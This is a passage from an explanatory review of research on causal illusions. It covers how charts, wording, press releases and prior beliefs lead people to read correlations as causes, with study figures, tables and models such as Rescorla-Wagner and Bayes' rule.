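Later work also suggests that scatterplots make a correlation look less causal than other charts do. In the second study in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, 229 people rated causal links from 1 to 5 after seeing charts with five strengths of association. Going from the weakest association to the strongest raised the average rating by about 1.4 points for line charts, 1.2 for bar charts and 0.7 for scatterplots. But each type of chart had its own topics, with time series shown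 as lines and categories as bars, so differences between topics could explain the result. The strengths of association are also hard to compare across charts, because the strongest was a 45-degree slope in a line chart and one bar half the height of the other in a bar chart.

Choosing a scatterplot may weaken the illusion, but it won't remove it. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) makes the same point about Xiong and colleagues' results and recommends adding a comparison with similar cases.

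### Why the horizontal axis looks like the cause

Everyone who wrote a causal conclusion in the first experiment named the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. Bergstrom and West (2018), in *Why scatter plots suggest causality, and what we can do about it*, trace this habit to school. Mathematics students plot y = f(x), where x determines y, and chemistry students plot the amount of liquid they add on the horizontal axis and the resulting acidity on the vertical one. Statisticians likewise put the variable they predict from on the horizontal axis. After years of this, a reader may assume that the horizontal variable influences the vertical one even when whoever drew the chart did not intend that.

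Their example comes from the property website Zillow, which found that birth rates among women in their late twenties fell most in the US counties where home values had grown most. Zillow warned that this did not prove causation and suggested confounders, such as the cost of child care. MarketWatch, a financial news site, still headlined its story "Another adverse effect of high home prices: Fewer babies". A scatterplot with home values on the horizontal axis encourages readers to draw the same causal conclusion.

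Bergstrom and West propose a "diamond plot", a scatterplot rotated 45 degrees counterclockwise so that the origin is at the bottom. One axis rises to the right and the other to the left, so neither variable is on the vertical axis, where readers expect to see an effect. A point's height depends on the sum of its two values, and its sideways position depends on the difference between them. Positively correlated variables therefore form a tall cloud, and negatively correlated ones a wide cloud. If both variables have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, the cloud is twice as tall as it is wide. Bergstrom and West hope that the odd appearance will make readers stop and think about causation. They also sketch an interactive version that readers can turn to see either of the two ordinary scatterplots.

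Bergstrom and West had tried the diamond plot only informally, on colleagues and Twitter users, when they proposed it. They planned a study to test whether ordinary scatterplots suggest causes, whether diamond plots reduce the problem, and how much harder diamond plots are to read. No such study appears to have been published.

There is some indirect evidence on whether people are more likely to see a variable as the cause when it is on the horizontal axis. The results of Xiong and colleagues don't answer this, because their horizontal variable was often the more natural cause anyway. Few people would think that grades affect whether students eat breakfast, whichever axis grades were on. In 3 of the 36 scatterplots in *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026), the more natural cause, alcohol consumption, was on the vertical axis and blood pressure was on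 the horizontal one. Every participant who saw these charts still treated alcohol as the influence and blood pressure as the result.

The researchers describe this as a small exploratory test, and it used a link that most people already believed was causal. It shows that prior knowledge can override axis placement. Placement could still matter when people have no idea which variable is the cause, which is when a diamond plot would be most useful. A better test would use unfamiliar variables and swap the axes for half of the participants.

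Rotation may also have a drawback. Gattis and Holyoak (1994), in *How Graphs Mediate Analog and Symbolic Representation*, gave psychology students graphs of altitude and temperature with two lines, and asked whether one variable changed faster or slower along the second line than along the first. In an experiment with 136 students, 93% answered correctly when that variable was on the vertical axis, and 46% when it was on the horizontal axis. In another, with 139 students, the figures were 92% and 54%, and it made no overall difference whether the question was about the cause or the effect. People read a steeper line as a faster change in whatever is on the vertical axis. Putting the effect there makes it easy to see how quickly the effect changes, and a diamond plot loses that advantage.

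### Does adding a chart persuade by itself?

Charts could also encourage causal beliefs by looking scientific. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported an experiment in which participants read that a new drug had cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87% to 47%, and some also saw a bar chart of these two numbers. Of the 29 people who saw the chart, 28 said the drug really reduced illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who only read the text. A second experiment, in which the drug cut illness from 83% to 63%, gave a similar result.

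Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking people, about half an hour later, by what percentage the drug had reduced illness. That question tested memory more than understanding, because the answer was one of only three numbers in the text. In four replications with a total of 623 people, Dragicevic and Jansen instead asked participants to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it.

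The researchers who ran the replications expected the chart to raise belief in the drug, as in the original study, but it did not. In the first replication, 87% of those who saw the chart said the drug reduced illness, against 90% of those who did not. The second and third, which used the 83% and 63% figures, also found no sign of a persuasive effect. These three replications recruited online workers internationally, so the fourth used only people in the US, as the original study had. In the fourth, the chart clearly lowered belief in the drug.

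The evidence that the chart improved understanding is also weak. In the first replication, people who saw it made errors about 35% smaller on the 20-person question. In the other three, their errors were 3% to 22% smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. The first replication, like the original experiment, spelled out all the numbers in words, so the chart may only have made up for awkward text. In the later ones, people without a chart also saw the two key numbers as numerals. Combining all four replications, Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that the chart probably helped understanding slightly and very likely made people believe in the drug less.

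They could not explain why their results differed from the original. The results differed most among people who saw no chart, who believed in the drug much more than their counterparts in Tal and Wansink's study. The original groups had only about 30 people each, so chance may have played a part.

Tal defended the work in Discover magazine's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018), saying that another researcher had reanalysed one of his data sets and got the same result. A reanalysis can catch errors in calculation, but it can't show that the effect would appear in new participants. By then, journals had retracted several of Wansink's papers, though not this one. FORRT's replication database entry, *Blinded with science*, lists only Dragicevic and Jansen's attempt and records it as failed.

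Charts can still persuade people sometimes. In experiments by Pandey and colleagues, cited by Dragicevic and Jansen, charts were more persuasive than tables for people who were neutral or already sympathetic, but tables were more persuasive for people who were opposed. Dragicevic and Jansen found a similar pattern in their own fourth replication, where the chart did worst among people who doubted that a drug company could make such a drug. Pandey and colleagues could not tell whether their charts persuaded people by their appearance or by the information in them.

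In the drug experiments, the numbers seemed to come from a clinical trial, so people who believed in the drug after seeing them were not making a mistake. But when a scatterplot appears beside a causal claim it cannot support, as in the system tested in *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020), any belief it adds is unwarranted.

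## Do written reports of a correlation lead readers to infer a cause?

Leaving out the chart doesn't stop readers from inferring a cause, as the text version in Xiong and colleagues' first experiment showed. But a writer can tell readers how the researchers got their result, and can choose between "causes" and "is linked to". Psychologists and statisticians have tested whether readers pay attention to the method or the wording.

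### Experiments and surveys described in words

Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015), in *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, had people read a short description of an invented study and choose which conclusions they could draw from it. Some read about an experiment, and others read about a study in which the researchers measured things without changing them. According to Dolan (2026), in *Correlation vs causation*, the topics were video games and aggression, self-esteem and academic performance, and pornography and marital satisfaction.

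Bleske-Rechek describes the self-esteem version in the Quillette article *The Other Crisis in Psychology* (2019). One group read about an experiment in which researchers gave messages promoting self-esteem to a random selection of students and then measured academic performance. The other group read about a study that simply measured self-esteem and performance. Both descriptions ended by saying that the study had found a positive correlation between self-esteem and performance. Only the first group had grounds for concluding that self-esteem improves performance, yet both groups were equally likely to conclude it.

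Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022) report in *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* that, across the three topics, 63% of participants drew causal conclusions from the non-experimental study, about the same share as from the experiment. The participants were people in restaurants, and Bleske-Rechek adds that they made this mistake about equally often whatever their level of education.

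So these readers did not distinguish the survey from the experiment. Nearly two-thirds drew a causal conclusion that the survey couldn't support, and roughly a third missed the one that the experiment did support. The last line of the descriptions may partly explain this, at least for the self-esteem topic. "Positive correlation" is an odd way to report an experiment, and a reader who skipped to the result would have seen the same words in either version.

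Participants also preferred causes that matched their intuitions. Many concluded that high self-esteem leads to better grades, but far fewer concluded the reverse. Bleske-Rechek argues that if either causes the other, research suggests that good grades lead to high self-esteem.

People can use information about a study's design when someone tells them what it means. Seifert and colleagues describe an experiment by Steffens and colleagues in which students rejected causal claims more often when the evidence was correlational than when it came from an experiment. But every report the students read included a statement that random assignment rules out alternative explanations and that the study's procedure did or did not do so. Seifert and colleagues think the experiment may overestimate how well people avoid mistaking correlation for causation, because news reports increasingly leave out the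 information readers need to judge the evidence.

### Adding a sentence of explanation

Researchers who find a correlation usually suggest a reason for it. Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, tested how such explanations affect readers, using a quiz question in a large online course on data analysis. Students answered the question in two runs of the course, 20,257 in January 2013 and another 1,762 that October.

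The students had learned to classify analyses by their goal. An inferential analysis is meant to describe an association in a larger population, while a causal analysis is meant to show how changing one thing affects another. In the quiz, they read about researchers who took a random sample of people, found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer, and claimed that the two were related in the wider population. The right answer was "inferential". A randomly chosen half also read that the researchers thought the relationship arose because cigarette smoke contains known carcinogens, such as arsenic and benzene, which make lung cells cancerous.

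The course software could show only four answers at a time, so about a quarter of the students did not have "causal" as an option. These are the January results for one of the groups that did, a total of 5,088 students:

| Answer chosen | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential (correct) | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| Causal | 31.8% | 16.6% |
| Predictive | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Mechanistic | 3.5% | 1.2% |

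In one January group, adding a single sentence nearly doubled the share who called the study causal. In the other two January groups that could choose "causal", it added 14.5 and 15.8 percentage points, and in October it added between 14 and 20 points.

One reviewer's main concern, published in PeerJ's *Review History* (2018), was that smoking does cause lung cancer. The reviewer also objected that Myint and colleagues had tested only one example and had presented the explanation as an established fact instead of a guess. The editor didn't require further experiments, but the published title names smoking and cancer, as the reviewer had suggested.

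Students' prior knowledge of smoking can't by itself explain the gap, because they were randomly assigned to read the extra sentence or not. Another reviewer made this point and was surprised that so few students chose "causal" without the extra sentence. But a familiar, true explanation probably persuades people more than a speculative one, and Myint and colleagues expect that the effect would have been smaller with a different example.

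The first reviewer raised a less prominent but more serious objection, that in everyday speech "analysis" can include the explanation. The course had also taught students to classify analyses by their goal, and researchers who explain how smoke makes cells cancerous do seem to have a causal goal. Some students may therefore have answered "causal" because the researchers believed the link was causal, without misjudging what the data could show. The experiment shows that an explanation changes how people classify a study, but because nobody asked the students whether smoking causes cancer, it doesn't show that an explanation changes what they believe about the cause.

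### "Causes", "can", "may" and "is linked to"

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines, such as "being breast fed makes children behave better", by how far one thing caused the other. Readers treated direct statements, with verbs such as "makes" or "increases", as the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase". Below these, they did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked" or "associated with".

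Journalists' style guides treat "may make" as a stronger claim than "might make" or "could make", according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. But readers saw the three phrases as interchangeable and rated them as no more causal than a plain statement of correlation, and sometimes as less causal.

Taken literally, "might cause" is a tentative causal claim, while "associated with" claims only a correlation. If readers treat the two alike, they may be reading "might cause" as a mere association or "associated with" as a possible cause. Ranking phrases by how causal they sound can't distinguish these explanations, because even the lowest-ranked phrase could still sound fairly causal.

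Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, tested whether readers infer a cause from a reported correlation. They used made-up words so that nobody could have prior beliefs about what caused what. Participants read sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose which of the two caused the other. In the first study, 77% chose the second thing named as the cause, but this odd preference disappeared when they repeated the question in their next study.

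Participants favored one answer much more strongly when the sentence mentioned a risk or a probability. When they read that one made-up thing "is associated with" a higher or lower risk or probability of another, they picked the first as the cause 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the wording. When the names were just letters, they did so 82% to 87% of the time.

Those participants had to choose a cause. In a third study, 100 new people could also answer that the two things were not directly related but that a third factor was causally related to both. Most people chose this answer when the sentence said only "associated with", though 47% still said that one thing caused the other. For the sentences about risk and probability, the most common answer was still that the first thing caused the second.

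Even the third study offered no fully correct answer, because a statement of association doesn't show whether one thing directly causes the other or a third factor explains the link. Someone who wanted to reply "I can't tell" had to pick another answer. But if people had been guessing, they would not have agreed so strongly on the direction of causation.

Their choice may also reflect how scientists write. A researcher who suspects that a drug harms the liver will write that the drug is associated with a higher risk of liver disease, and will hardly ever name the disease first. So naming a thing first may suggest that it is the cause, as placing it on the horizontal axis of a scatterplot may. Gershman and Ullman similarly suggest that people take the writer to be hinting at a cause.

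### Wording compared with topic

Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, compared six wordings in an introductory statistics course at a large American university. Each student read about four invented findings, all in the same randomly assigned style. For vaping and anxiety among college students, the styles were:

- Vaping "caused" an increase in anxiety, or "led to" one.
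- Vaping was associated with "an increased level" of anxiety, or with "higher levels" of it.
- Students who vaped had higher levels of anxiety, followed either by the remark that they might have been more anxious before they started or by the same point in the mouths of sceptics.

Students then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the relationship was causal. Hill and colleagues asked whether one thing had "made" the other happen, avoiding the word "cause" so as not to reveal what they were studying.

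In the first survey, which 661 students completed at the start of the course, confidence was not noticeably higher after "caused" and "led to" than after "associated with". It was clearly lower only when the description included another possible explanation. In the second survey, which 473 students completed near the end of the course, the explicitly causal wordings raised confidence, and the other four differed little. The change could be because the students had learned about causal inference, but the second survey also used new topics, and Hill and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

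Wording made a difference of at most about 7 points. Average confidence was above 50 in both surveys, even though two-thirds of the students had read wording that Hill and colleagues meant to indicate only an association.

The topic mattered more. In the first survey, students were more confident that vaping raises anxiety and that studying abroad raises graduation rates than they were that yoga prevents broken bones in older people or that after-school tutoring improves reading. Their confidence about studying abroad is hard to justify, because students who can afford a term overseas and are doing well enough to take one would probably graduate anyway. Hill and colleagues suspect that students relied more on their prior beliefs than on the evidence. Xiong and colleagues found the same imbalance with charts.

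These ratings don't show how many students made a mistake. Students who read that researchers had found vaping "caused" anxiety had reason to be confident, if they trusted the researchers. Worryingly, students who read "associated with" were about as confident at the start of the course.

### Careful language and expert readers

Psychologists conventionally avoid "causes" when they report a study without random assignment, and write "predicts" or "is associated with" instead. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, suspected that this wording makes weak studies look better. The title refers to a castle with a comfortable courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte). Grosz and colleagues had used the image to describe researchers who benefit from the interesting causal reading of a result but, when challenged, retreat to the safe claim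 that two things are correlated.

The experiment had 142 participants, mostly psychology faculty, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Each read summaries of two invented studies, one in causal wording and the other in statistical wording. In one study, researchers had used a large national data set to relate children's scientific reasoning at the start of kindergarten to whether they later went to college, adjusting for household income, gender and ethnicity. Half of the participants read that better reasoning "causes" a 7-point rise in the chance of going to college, and the other half read that it "predicted" one. Both versions ended with the same recommendation for more and better early science teaching.

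| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Statistical wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of design and analysis | 3.24 | 2.80 |
| Support for the recommendation | 2.24 | 2.07 |

Participants rated the same study nearly half a point higher when it was described with the word "predicts". This isn't necessarily a mistake, because adjusting for three background factors may be enough to predict who goes to college but far from enough to show why, as one participant commented.

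The recommendation is a better test, because more science teaching will raise college attendance only if reasoning skills affect attendance. The wording doesn't change how well the data support the recommendation, so both versions should get the same rating. After adjusting for reading order, Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues found that participants rated the support 0.2 points higher with the statistical wording, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the 55 people who met all their preset criteria. These experts rated the support as weak in both versions, and the statistical wording did not make them more cautious about the policy.

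Most exclusions were for wrong answers to a question about how many of the two summaries used explicitly causal language. The right answer was one, but 53 people answered "both". Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues suspect that many of them read "predict" as a causal word.

They propose that psychologists testing a causal theory should use causal language openly and state the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers judge the study as an attempt to find a cause. They admit that this could produce stronger claims without stronger evidence. Adams and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this, since ordinary readers take "makes" and "increases" as stronger claims than "associated with".

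### How often press releases overstate a correlation

News readers often get wording that a university press office has already simplified. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. Of the press releases, 33% contained exaggerated causal claims, meaning claims stronger than those in the journal article.

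In *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 81% of news stories were exaggerated when the press release was, compared with 18% when it was not. The figures were 80% and 26% in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), a similar study of press releases from journals.

These results are also correlations. A press officer and a journalist who never reads the press release may both be tempted to overstate the same finding. Randomly changing the wording of press releases would test this. The research group later attempted such a trial with nine UK press offices, as its members explain in The Conversation.

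The share of overstated press releases depends heavily on which phrases count as overstatements. Adams and colleagues reanalysed the 2011 press releases using a scale based on how readers rank the phrases. When only direct causal statements and "can cause" counted as too strong for correlational evidence, the share was 19%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, used a computer program to detect overstatements and found them in 22% of press releases on observational studies. Overstatements were one and a half times as common in press releases from universities as in those from journal publishers.

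The 2014 study attracted wide attention, including from press officers. To see whether anything changed, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared press releases from the first six months of 2014 and of 2015. The releases came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, the medical journal that had published the study. They removed all references to the year so that the people coding the claims wouldn't know which period a release came from. The figures for 2011 come from the reanalysis, which used slightly different methods.

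| Causal overstatements (95% confidence interval) | 2011 | Early 2014 | Early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases | 19% (14–25%) | 28% (16–45%) | 13% (6–25%) |
| News stories | 32% (24–41%) | 30% (17–47%) | 20% (11–32%) |

The rate of overstatement in press releases halved after the study came out, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The comparison covers 98 press releases, so if they were split about evenly between the two periods, the drop amounts to roughly seven press releases. The rate was also higher in 2014 than in 2011, so 2014 may just have been a bad year. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their own evidence is correlational. Yu and colleagues found that the rate of overstatement had fallen slightly over about ten years, which suggests that some decline might have happened without the publicity.

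The fall in overstated news stories could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues calculate that only a small fall should be expected. If about 70% of overstated press releases lead to overstated news, and about 15% of the others do, then cutting the rate of overstatement in press releases from 28% to 13% would cut the rate in news only from about 30% to 22%. That is close to what they observed, though the calculation assumes that press releases influence the news.

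Scientists, as well as press officers, make unjustified causal claims about correlational research. Bratton and colleagues started with 168 press releases about correlational studies and found that around 40% of the journal articles behind them already contained causal claims. They excluded those cases, so their figures don't include press officers who simply repeated a scientist's unjustified claim. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues found a similar problem in psychology when they reviewed 660 articles from 11 well-known journals. More than half of the articles that used causal language reported correlational research.

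## Why do people infer causes from correlations?

Restaurant customers, statistics students and psychologists who publish in well-known journals all infer causes from correlations, so a lack of education can't be the whole reason. People may believe in the cause before they see any data. Repeated coincidences may link two events in memory. People may stop thinking once they have a story that fits, or take a reported correlation as the writer's hint that one thing causes the other. The inference may also be partly reasonable. These explanations are compatible, but each fits some experiments much better than others.

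### Beliefs people already hold

In the experiments on charts and wording, the topic changed people's causal ratings more than the chart type or verb did. In the first study in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, 92 people saw no chart. They answered questions such as how much an increase in computer speed would cause an increase in laptop price, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Of the 56 pairs of variables, 50 came from popular data sets, five came from a collection of absurd correlations, and the last was "Variable A" and "Variable B".

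Participants agreed closely about the extreme cases. Of the 92 people, 86 gave the lowest score to ice cream sales causing shark attacks, and 85 gave a 4 or 5 to alcohol causing liver disorders. For Variable A and Variable B, the answers spread across the whole scale.

A different group of 229 people rated the same pairs next to charts, and they gave higher ratings to links that the first group had found plausible. Because the groups were different, the research can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The published coefficients imply that a line chart with a flat line, which shows no relationship, gets a rating of about 2.0 for an implausible link (average rating of 2.0 from the first group) and about 3.0 for a plausible one (3.7). Replacing the flat line with the steepest one adds about 1.5 points for the implausible link and 1.2 for the plausible one.

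The researchers also fitted a simple formula, in which a rating moves 0.37 of the way from the prior to the association in the chart. This figure is hard to interpret because they subtracted the prior from both the ratings and the association before relating the two. Given how much the priors and associations varied, random answers would have produced a figure of about 0.26.

In a 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested whether prior beliefs also affect what people notice. They chose nine scatterplots that had divided ten pilot participants evenly over whether a trend or clusters stood out more, and labeled each plot in several ways. Sixty online participants then each wrote their main observation about nine charts. When the labels included a link that most people think is causal, such as horsepower and car price, 34% of the 360 answers used explicitly causal words and 89% described the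 trend. When the labels included only implausible links, such as savings and credit risk, fewer than 3% of the 180 answers used causal words and 31% described the trend.

The gap is very large for charts with the same dots. But someone who writes that horsepower makes cars more expensive may be reporting what they already knew rather than inferring it from the chart.

People still gave the causal claim high ratings when Xiong and colleagues labelled the grouped charts only with letters, so prior beliefs about the variables can't explain those ratings.

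### Coincidences that build a link

Another explanation comes from research on how animals learn that one event signals another. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for this kind of learning, which Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, applied to the useless medicine:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

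V is the strength of the link between a possible cause and recovery, and ΔV is how much it changes after the person sees one patient. λ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. ΣV is the total strength of all the possible causes present, so it measures how strongly the person expected a recovery. The difference between λ and ΣV is the surprise, and α and β set how much the person learns from it.

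The rule has two possible causes to work with. One is the medicine, which only some patients take. The other is the background, meaning everything that all patients share, such as the illness running its course. In their simulation, Barberia and colleagues used rates that add 24% of each surprise to the medicine, if the patient took it, and 12% to the background. These are the results for five patients:

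| Patient | Expected (ΣV) | Surprise | Medicine afterwards | Background afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treated, recovered | 0 | +1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2. Treated, recovered | 0.36 | +0.64 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 3. Treated, did not recover | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4. Untreated, recovered | 0.13 | +0.87 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 5. Treated, recovered | 0.48 | +0.52 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The medicine ends up with more credit than the background, although the only untreated patient recovered too.

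Under this rule the illusion is temporary. When untreated patients recover, only the background gains strength, and as the background alone comes to predict the true recovery rate, the medicine's strength falls toward 0. If three-quarters of patients take the medicine and three-quarters recover with or without it, the medicine's average strength peaks at about 0.4 after about nine patients, then falls to about 0.2 after 48 and almost to 0 after 288. The rule also produces both density effects, because common recoveries create more coincidences between treatment and recovery, and common treatment leaves few untreated patients to correct the illusion.

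People's ratings do not fall in this way. In Barberia and colleagues' 288-patient experiment, students who rated the medicine only at the end gave it an average of 55, almost the same as the average from others who rated it after 48 patients. The data were about five times more likely if the extra patients made no difference to the ratings than if they did. The students did learn that most untreated patients recover, but they did not think any less of the medicine. Asked to predict whether each patient would recover, they said yes for untreated patients 50% of the time in the first 48 cases and 73% of the time in the last 48, close to the true 75%.

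The rule could still fit this result if people learn much more slowly than the simulation assumed. With β at about 0.05 instead of 0.6, it predicts the same strength for the medicine after 48 patients, when the strength is still rising, as after 288, when it has fallen back. It predicts a strength roughly a quarter higher at about 120 patients, but no group in the experiment gave its first rating then.

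Barberia and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that people compare the two recovery rates but give too little weight to the untreated patients. If both rates are 75%, someone who gives the untreated patients half weight would score the medicine at 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, however many patients they see. Their suggestion also fits the lower ratings given by people who had to estimate both recovery rates repeatedly, although García‐Arch and colleagues found in a reanalysis that only 41% of them belonged to a group whose ratings fell.

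The Rescorla-Wagner rule also applies only when people see cases one after another. But people who saw the headache patients in a table had nearly as strong an illusion as people who saw them one at a time, so gradual learning from coincidences can't be the only source of the illusion.

### Stopping at the first explanation

Someone who decides that breakfast helps students think may never ask whether organized students are more likely to eat it. *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* (2021) found that people who need little evidence to reach a conclusion in other tasks also tend to have stronger causal illusions.

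People also often fail to look for the evidence that would correct them. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2026), in *Thinking fast and biased*, let 200 people decide which of 30 patients should get a drug, and 87 of them gave it to every patient. This is a poor way to test a drug because it leaves no untreated patients for comparison, but the participants were imagining they were doctors, and a doctor has a reason to give everyone a drug that might work.

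García-Arch and colleagues describe a related finding by Béghin and colleagues, who used a separate reasoning test to sort people into two types. Some people mainly estimate how likely a conclusion is, and their causal ratings depended on how often the outcome followed the supposed cause. Others look for counterexamples, and their ratings depended on how often the outcome happened without the cause. Considering those cases should protect them from the illusion.

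People can think of other explanations for a correlation, but they may do so selectively. Wang and colleagues also asked ten people who were familiar with statistical graphs to think aloud in interviews. They mostly suggested hidden factors when a strong pattern contradicted their beliefs. One participant was shocked by a chart in which people with more savings were a higher credit risk, and suggested that they also made riskier investments. Another wrote "Don't trust it" on a chart in which coffee drinkers got better grades. By contrast, when a chart showed car prices rising with horsepower, a participant said that it fitted their assumptions and guessed that the highest dots were race cars. Ten interviews are too few to show how strong this tendency is.

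People can think of a third factor and still treat a link as causal, as some participants did in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues. Failing to think of other causes also explains belief in the useless medicine less well when participants see every patient, because they can see the untreated patients recover and don't have to imagine another cause.

### A hint from the writer

Readers usually assume that a writer has a reason for mentioning two things together. *Form and function*, a paper on how optional words such as "that" affect causal inferences, reviews evidence that readers favor causal links between sentences, and that such links help them understand and remember a text. After reading "Ana skipped breakfast. She failed the test," many readers will infer that she failed because she skipped breakfast. Writers seem to rely on this, since they rarely marked causal relations with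 a connecting word in a large collection of newspaper articles.

Gershman and Ullman's results with made-up words such as "Themaglin" support this explanation, since most participants read "is associated with an increased risk of" as causal. However, Gershman and Ullman could not rule out two other explanations. People may have understood "Themaglin" as "taking Themaglin", which describes an action, or they may have simply matched their answers to the direction of the change in risk.

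After reading the plain phrase "is associated with", most people who could choose a third factor did so. If readers assumed that nobody would mention a link unless it was causal, this phrase should have suggested a cause as strongly as the words about risk did. Much of the suggestion seems to come from that wording about risk.

A writer's hint also can't explain what people conclude from patients they see for themselves. But by asking how effective a medicine is, researchers may themselves hint that it has some effect.

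### How much belief a correlation justifies

A correlation should raise belief in a cause, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that breakfast improves grades. Suppose also that a correlation appears in 90% of cases where one thing causes the other, and in 30% of cases where it doesn't, because of confounders, reverse causation or chance. After seeing a correlation, the person should believe in the cause with a probability of:

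(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

Out of 100 such questions, 30 involve a real cause, and 27 of those show a correlation. The other 70 involve no real cause, but 21 of them also show a correlation. So 27 of the 48 correlations, or 56%, reflect a real cause.

The answer depends heavily on the starting belief and on how often correlations appear without a cause:

| Belief before seeing the correlation | Belief after, if 30% of non-causal cases show one | Belief after, if 60% do |
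|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The last row starts from 63, the average rating that causal claims got without data in the pilot survey by Xiong and colleagues. After seeing data, people gave ratings of 67 to 77. If ratings are read as probabilities, which is a rough approximation, that increase was too small compared with the 30% column and about right compared with the 60% column. Nobody knows the true percentage, so the ratings alone can't show that people overreacted.

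A second survey with the same confounder will find the same correlation whether or not breakfast helps, so it adds very little evidence. Someone who repeated the calculation as if the second survey were independent would wrongly go from 0.56 to 0.79.

Dismissing a correlation as evidence of a cause is also a mistake. *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology* (2025) reports that students fairly often conclude that no causal relationship can exist in a correlational study. The slogan "correlation does not imply causation" may be partly responsible. In logic, "imply" means "guarantee", but in everyday speech it means "suggest", and a correlation often does suggest a cause.

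Expectations about the outcome also matter when people see cases one at a time. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* (Blanco and Matute, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants were asked to imagine that they were scientists in a space colony, testing whether a chemical gave alien eggs a mutation. The chemical had no effect. Some participants first watched 20 untreated eggs and so learned how common the mutation was. Then everyone saw 50 more eggs and chose which ones to treat. The mutation was common in the first experiment (65 people) and rare in the second (130 people).

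| Group | Mutations expected per 100 untreated eggs | Mutations per 100 eggs in the test | Average rating of the chemical (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common mutation, no preview | 40 | 70 | 51 |
| Common mutation, preview | 64 | 70 | 33 |
| Rare mutation, preview | 26 | 30 | 32 |
| Rare mutation, no preview | 40 | 30 | 24 |

The ratings follow the gap between the number of mutations people expected without the chemical and the number they saw. People who expected 40 and saw 70 attributed much of the result to the chemical. Relying on expectations would be sensible if they had nothing else to go on, but they left more than a third of the eggs untreated and could have compared the two sets.

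The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains the first experiment well, because the background was already associated with the mutations. But it can't easily explain why a preview of a rare mutation raised ratings from 24 to 32, since under the rule a preview can only strengthen the background's association with the mutation. That difference was barely statistically significant, so it isn't strong evidence against the rule.

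Blanco and Matute favor the explanation that people give more weight to more informative cases. If two unrelated things each happen 10% of the time, they will occur together in only 1% of cases, and both will be absent in 81%, so seeing them together is much better evidence that they are related than seeing neither. This advantage shrinks or reverses when the events are common.

However, sensible weighting can't justify the final ratings. In the group that expected 40 mutations and saw 70, people estimated that 52 out of 100 treated eggs and 60 out of 100 untreated ones would have the mutation. Their own estimates imply that the chemical made the mutation slightly less likely, but they rated its effectiveness in causing the mutation at 51.

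### Intuitive and deliberate thinkers

If causal illusions come from quick, intuitive judgments, they should be stronger in people who trust their intuition. Blanco and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Saltor and colleagues in which people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, had weaker illusions. But illusions were not reliably weaker in people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence that contradicts one's beliefs.

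Blanco and colleagues then ran two pre-registered experiments, publishing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. In each, 200 participants judged a useless drug and answered a 24-item questionnaire about how they think. In the first experiment, participants chose which patients to treat, and their average rating of the drug was 66. In the second, participants watched 40 patients, half of whom got the drug, and the average rating was 51.

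| Correlation between thinking style and rating of the drug | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Close-minded thinking (dogmatism) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Preference for intuitive thinking | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Preference for effortful thinking | −0.06 | −0.04 |

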